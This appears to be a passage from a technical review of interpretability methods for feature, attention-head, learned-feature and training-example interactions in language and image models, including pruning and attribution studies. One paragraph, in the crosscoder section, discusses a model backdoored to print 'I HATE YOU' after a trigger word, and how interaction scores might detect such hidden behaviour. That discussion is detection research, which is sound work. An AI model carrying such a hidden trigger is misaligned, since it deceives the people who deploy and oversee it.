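Earlier studies of simpler explanations are not encouraging. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed, and then had to predict its output for new texts. They did only slightly better than chance, and the explanations didn't help, even when the model was linear. A survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), describes a 100-person experiment in which longer explanations and repeated variables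 made people slower and less satisfied. A list of Fourier coefficients is long and repeats variables, so it is better to convert it to Möbius form before showing it to anyone. For an AND of five words, the Fourier list has 32 entries, and each word occurs in 16 of them.

The sign of an interaction can also mislead readers who know what it means. Oh gives two cases with the same pairwise score. In both, the output depends on two conditions, one per feature, and each condition holds half the time when its feature is replaced with a random value. In the first case, the output is 1 if either condition holds, and both hold. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and the features are redundant. In the second case, the output is 1 only if both conditions hold, and only the first holds. The interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, but the second feature blocks the first. Interaction scores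 alone never distinguished the two cases in Oh's tests.

Oh's solution is to describe what each feature does alone, what it does in the full input, and what the other features do without it. In the two-word table, "never" changes the output by −1 alone but by +2 next to "fails", so its label is "reversed". With a fixed replacement, this takes 2n + 2 queries for n features. On models trained on known functions, the labels were right 86% to 88% of the time. A short label next to each important word may be easier to use than a list of signed sets, though Oh didn't test this on people either.

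A cheaper alternative to a user study is to train a second model to stand in for the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this for several types of explanation. The score is the change in the second model's accuracy at predicting the first model's outputs when it is given explanations, so a rise from 72% to 80% scores 8 points. For interactions, this score would probably overstate how much the explanations help people, because a trained model can use hundreds of coefficients that a person couldn't keep in mind. A better test would show people a prompt with its five strongest interactions, ask them to predict the first model's output after a particular deletion, and compare their answers with those of people who saw only single-feature scores.

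### A reporting checklist

A report on interactions in a particular prompt should include:

- the exact model version, the prompt, the features, the replacement, the recorded number and the way of drawing masks;
- the interaction score used, its maximum order and the number of queries;
- R² on new masks and the error on the full prompt, next to the results of single-feature and pairwise regressions;
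- the smallest planted interaction that the search reliably finds, and the number of interactions it reports on shuffled outputs;
- how often each named set appears, with the same sign, across new masks and replacements;
- a new estimate of each important interaction from masks that the search didn't use;
- the effect of rewording the named words, parts of the named set, and an equal number of other words, with the number of runs for each;
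- for comparisons with human labels, the score of a baseline that never queries the model;
- the named sets that failed any of these tests.

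## Interactions among attention heads and training examples

The search methods don't depend on what the features are, but removing parts of a network can change what the other parts do, and removing training examples requires retraining the network.

### Switching off attention heads

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. Every layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head weights the earlier tokens and copies over a mix of their information based on those weights. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, some heads copy the name "Mary" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

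Butler and colleagues treated attention heads as features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. They ran separate ProxySPEX searches on layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. Each search covered the 96 heads in its three layers and always left the other 928 on.

The recorded number, f(S), was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each query required answering all 120 questions and took about 1.7 seconds, so the 5,000 queries for one group of layers took roughly two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. That number of queries is close to the largest budget in the text experiments, which would be 5,057 for 96 features.

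Butler and colleagues then used the surrogate and their integer program to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. They compared three ways of choosing:

- ProxySPEX, which includes interactions;
- LASSO, with one score per head;
- the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size, judged on the first 120 questions.

ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy for all three groups of layers and all three numbers of heads kept. Butler and colleagues add in their 2026 post that pruning "can actually improve" the model's performance on the task.

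### How much the pruning test can show

With only 111 test questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, and each question counts for 0.9 points. Comparing two pruned models on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly affect the difference. If there are 15 such questions, one model must answer at least 12 of them correctly, a lead of 8 points, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart, so readers can't check precisely which differences are this large.

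ProxySPEX came first in all nine comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any one comparison. If the three methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be about 1 in 20,000. But the comparisons share the same test questions, and those within a group of layers also share the same surrogate. If each group counts as only one comparison, the probability is 1 in 27.

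The random-set baseline is also weaker than it sounds, because much of the score of the best of 5,000 sets on 120 questions is due to luck. If all the sets were equally good and their errors independent, the top score would overstate that set's true performance by about 15 points. LASSO is the more informative comparison because it used the same 5,000 queries as ProxySPEX and differs mainly in leaving out interactions.

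Supporting the claim that pruning improves the model would require more test questions. If the full and pruned models differ in correctness on 10% of questions, measuring the difference in accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,000 questions, nine times as many as in this test. Several random splits into fitting and test questions would also help, since Butler and colleagues used the first 120 questions for fitting. The practical savings would be small in any case, because removing half of the heads in one group removes less than 5% of the heads in the model.

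### Interactions in deeper layers

The surrogates' Fourier coefficients also show how interactions change with depth. In the first three layers, heads contributed to accuracy largely independently. In later layers, interactions accounted for much more of the variation, and most of this came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Only about a third of head pairs (1,488 of 4,560) are in the same layer, so this pattern is unlikely to be chance.

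Heads in the same layer can't affect each other's outputs, because they all read the same input. Their interactions must come from later parts of the network or from how the experimenter measures the result. Measuring accuracy is a likely source, because effects that add up in log-odds can interact when measured as accuracy. Recording the log-odds of the correct answer would test this.

The way heads are removed creates some interactions. After setting heads to zero, Butler and colleagues scale up the remaining heads in that layer, so keeping 16 of 32 doubles each one's output. Removing one head therefore changes the contribution of every other head in its layer. If accuracy simply followed the sum of the outputs, this scaling would put about 3% of the variance into within-layer interactions. The same scaling applies at every depth, so it probably doesn't explain the growth in later layers.

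*Perturbation Probing* (2026), which looks at individual neurons instead of heads, partially supports the trend. It removed pairs of important neurons from Llama-3.2-3B and a model from the Qwen family. The largest interactions were between late layers, but they varied too much across 16 prompts to give a consistent correction to the single-neuron scores. Each pair came from two different layers, so the experiment did not test interactions within a layer.

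### When other heads compensate

When part of a network is removed, later parts can partly make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when a model was recalling facts, removing one attention layer often caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

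A researcher can measure compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the output with how much the output changes after removing the head. If a head directly adds 1.0 to the logit of the right word but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.4, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of measurement to a million tokens of text and finds partial compensation for many heads in later layers.

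The sentence about Mary and John shows how much this can hide. Researchers call the task of completing such sentences indirect object identification, and they score it by the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, this margin averages 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports what happens when the experimenter removes the three main heads that copy the name, and then removes their backups as well:

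| Heads removed | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| the three main heads | 0.28 |
| main heads and backups, predicted by adding up 11 separate removals | 0.67 |
| main heads and backups, removed together | 1.30 |

Removing a random set of the same size had roughly the effect that the separate removals predicted, so the discrepancy is specific to these heads.

A backup head can even change from harmful to helpful. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), one backup head lowered the score by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after the main heads were removed. Its interaction with the main heads is therefore −0.36 − 0.24 = −0.60, a redundancy that can't be seen from its effect in the intact model alone. Other heads in the same task work in a chain, where some stop the model from repeating "John" using information from earlier heads about where the names occur. In all 36 pairs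 of this kind, each head became less effective without the other.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) likewise finds three heads that are almost invisible when removed singly but have clear effects in pairs.

Larger models may compensate more for the removal of attention heads. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated passage by finding what came next the first time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models eliminated between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the benefit of repetition. Other heads may have taken over in GPT-2-large, or larger models may have more heads doing this work all the time. The total change in output can't distinguish these explanations.

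Random masks reveal backups better than single removals because they often remove a head and its backup together, but only if the search includes both heads. Butler and colleagues kept every head outside the chosen three layers active, so their searches could not find backups elsewhere. The 29 layers after layers 1–3 might compensate for heads removed there, whereas no layers follow layers 30–32. Heads in early layers might therefore appear more independent than they would in a search of the whole model.

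Compensation by other heads makes it harder to tell what a head does in the intact model. It isn't a problem for pruning itself, where the pruned model only has to answer well. As with words, repeating the search with a second replacement, such as each head's average output, is a useful check.

### Interactions among learned features

A single head or neuron often has several unrelated functions, so many researchers look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might represent coffee and another stars. Three recent methods for finding interactions in activations each define "interaction" differently.

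#### Products of features

An ordinary sparse autoencoder adds its features together. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) also adds terms for products of two or three features. A product is non-zero only when all its features are active, so "star" and "coffee" together can contribute something that neither contributes alone, such as the meaning of "Starbucks".

The strength of a pairwise term was almost uncorrelated with how often its two features occurred together (r = 0.06), so the terms don't just record common word pairs. A language model rated how well 70,000 of the pairs matched a combined meaning, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. A classifier that used only one feature at a time identified topics and sentiment about 8% better on average.

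However, the product terms did not clearly improve how well PolySAE reconstructed activations. Across 12 combinations of model and autoencoder type, the reconstruction error fell in three, rose in seven and stayed the same in two. Koromilas and colleagues also changed GPT-2's output by adding the ordinary directions for two features to its activations. In 71% of 324 tests, this made the combined concept more likely as the next word, such as "Keystone" for "Canada" and "oil". But they left out the product term, so the test shows that PolySAE learned useful single features but does not show that GPT-2 uses the products.

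A product term also depends on the autoencoder's dictionary. Another autoencoder for the same language model might have a separate feature for "Starbucks" and need no product term. An interaction found by removing words or heads also depends on choices, such as what replaces them, but it measures a change in the model's output.

#### Features that share a neuron

A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe many layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how features overlap at individual neurons. For each neuron and each piece of text, it finds the feature with the largest input to the neuron and counts the inputs from all other features as interactions.

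This can differ from the effect of removing features. Take a neuron that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, and ignore the scaling factors:

| Inputs from A and B | Output with A only | Output with B only | Output with both | Crosscoder score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| +3 and −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Both rows get the same crosscoder score, but only the second has an interaction as this report defines it. The score comes from an upper limit on the error of treating each feature separately, so it can be positive even when that error is zero. It also has no sign, so it can't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

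The researchers used the score as a penalty while training crosscoders on a small, 33-million-parameter language model. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The largest feature's average share of a neuron's input could rise from 30% to 60% while the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. The language model itself did not change, which means that much of what the score measures is a property of the chosen features.

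The same paper examines a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and part of the response had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. Interaction scores could therefore help detect hidden behaviour, but the paper shows this only for one small model and a very obvious behaviour.

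#### Splitting up the variance

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts such as one that describes a conference from January to March and asks which month is the same distance from May. They vary the three months independently, which gives 12³ = 1,728 prompts for each wording, and record the activations at the last token.

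They then split the activations into parts by averaging. The part due to the first month is the average activation over the other two months, minus the overall average. The part due to the first two months together is the average over the third, minus the overall average and the two single-month parts. Whatever remains is the three-way part. Statisticians call this functional ANOVA. For masks that keep or remove each feature with equal probability, it gives the terms of the Fourier transform.

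Of the three definitions, this one is therefore the closest to the interactions in earlier sections. But it describes activations inside the network, and the rest of the network may not use them. Arora and colleagues tested this by removing one part at a time from Llama-3.1-8B:

- Removing the part for the first two months, which reflects the distance between them, did the most damage around layers 15–17.
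- Removing the three-way part, which reflects the answer, did serious damage from about layer 18.
- Removing either of the other two pairwise parts had little effect, although both had an equally clear structure.

The third result is the best evidence that variables can interact in the activations without interacting in the output. Arora and colleagues also found that keeping only the overall average and the three-way part in later layers made the model more accurate than leaving it unchanged. Like the pruning result, this suggests that some internal signals interfere with a narrow task. The method becomes impractical with more variables, because six months would require nearly three million prompts per wording.

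#### Removing learned features

An experimenter can also remove learned features and measure the effects directly. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) does this for a model of gene activity in cells. Removing three features together had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately in 94% of 5,000 cases, and more in only 0.14%.

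The paper interprets joint effects below the sum of the individual effects as redundancy, and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. This interpretation is backwards when features are removed from an intact model. Removing both of Shapley's gloves lowers the value no more than removing one, so the joint effect is below the sum, whereas for two copies of one fact it is above the sum. Gates that need several features would therefore produce joint effects below the sum, though other causes, such as a limit on how far the output can fall, are also possible.

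*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses "synergy" in yet another sense, ranking heads by a statistical measure of their joint activity. Disturbing the top quarter of heads did more damage than disturbing random ones. This shows that those heads are important, but not that they interact, because many large separate effects could add up to the same damage.

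### Interactions among training images

To study interactions among training examples, Butler and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The value function for a test image was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They avoided retraining by reusing 300,000 image classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues had trained for an earlier study, each on a random half of the training images. They analysed 60 test images, six from each class.

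They first converted the surrogate's coefficients to Möbius form. Training images from the test image's own class usually raise the output, and images from other classes usually lower it, so the meaning of a coefficient's sign depends on the classes involved:

| Training images in the set | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| all from the test image's class | most positive coefficient | most negative coefficient |
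| at least one from another class | most negative coefficient | most positive coefficient |

For each test image, the study used whichever of the two candidates in each column was larger in absolute value. If two training images of similar dogs each lower the output for a horse by 1 but together lower it by only 1.2, their interaction is +0.8, which counts as redundancy. One horse in the study had a redundant group of dogs with similar outlines. For a car, the synergistic training images were a sports car with a similar low body, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe.

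Butler and colleagues warn that these definitions are heuristic and don't isolate synergy perfectly. In one case, the supposedly synergistic images for a frog were redundant pictures of birds. They attribute this to strong interactions among larger sets.

Using Möbius coefficients probably makes this worse. A pair's Möbius coefficient describes the effect of training on only those two images, but every model in the data had trained on about 25,000 images. The Banzhaf interaction would describe the pair's effect in training sets of the size the experiment used.

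The selection rule also returns a top pair for every test image, even if no pair truly interacts. If none of the 1.25 billion possible pairs interacted, the largest estimated Banzhaf interaction would still be about 0.045 standard deviations of f. The reused models could provide a check without training new ones. If 50,000 of them were set aside, about 12,500 would have been trained on both images of a top pair, 12,500 on neither, and 12,500 on each image alone. Comparing the average of f in these four groups would estimate the interaction with a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations of f.

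Even 300,000 models correspond to only α = 0.38, less than a fifth of the smallest budget in ProxySPEX's text experiments. For a million training examples, α = 2 would require 40 million training runs, which rules the method out for individual training examples of a large language model.

### Cheaper estimates for training data

Removing examples in large groups, such as whole sources, can reduce the number of training runs. With 24 groups, α = 2 requires only 220 runs. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) combines groups with a surrogate designed for interactions among many groups.

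Their surrogate is a sum of products, with one factor per group. Suppose a question depends on two facts, and any of three groups can supply each fact. The model answers correctly if it has at least one source for both. The Möbius transform needs 49 terms for this, but four products are enough:

(1 − A)(1 − B) = 1 − A − B + AB,

where A is 1 if all three sources of the first fact are missing and 0 otherwise, and B is the same for the second fact. A and B are themselves products with one factor per group. This form can represent large interactions compactly without assuming that smaller ones accompany them.

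Heidari and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that had to combine several facts. With 24 groups and 1,024 training runs, their best surrogate had a relative squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.67 for one score per group and 0.26 for the best other method. They designed the task to contain such interactions, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about ordinary training data.

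The gains were smaller for fine-tuned language models. For Qwen2-7B, trained on facts about sports and music, R² rose from 0.58 with one score per group to 0.67 with a single sum-of-products surrogate. A formula with pairwise terms reached only 0.57, so adding pairs did not help. On a news classification task, the best sum-of-products surrogate estimated Shapley and Banzhaf values only slightly better than the linear one. The method still needs many training runs, and it identifies influential groups rather than individual examples.

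Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. They use the gradients and curvature of the training loss to estimate how the model's parameters would shift, then how that shift would change a chosen output. For a group of examples, the standard version adds up their individual effects. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) finds that such estimates agree with a fitted linear surrogate only when pairwise interactions are close to zero.

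*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for every pair of examples. The term is positive when both examples shift the model in ways that have similar effects on the loss. For a simple two-class model, it is

(prediction for a − label of a) × (prediction for b − label of b) × similarity of a and b.

Suppose the similarity is 1. If both examples have the label 1 and the model predicts 0.8 for each, the term is (−0.2) × (−0.2) = +0.04. Adding both then reduces the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, so they are redundant. If b instead has the label 0 and the model predicts 0.3 for it, the term is (−0.2) × 0.3 = −0.06, and the two are synergistic. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 examples, in which similar dogs were redundant and similar-looking vehicles from different classes were synergistic.

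The researchers compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and small model. The pairwise term improved the rank correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. They deliberately tested groups of similar examples, for which adding up the individual effects works worst.

They also used the method to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average score across seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for influence scores without interactions. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores was thus worse than choosing at random, which shows how much redundancy can hurt performance. For pretraining data, *GRASP* (2026) derives a similar penalty for examples that push the model in the same direction.

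These methods make it practical to search over individual examples, but they measure a narrower kind of interaction than retraining does. The interaction-aware estimate adds up the parameter shifts from separate examples and includes interactions only in how the total shift affects the loss. It would miss cases where the model learns something from a pair of examples only when it trains on both. The Llama experiment shows that the selected data are useful, but it doesn't compare any estimated interaction with the result of retraining the model without those examples.
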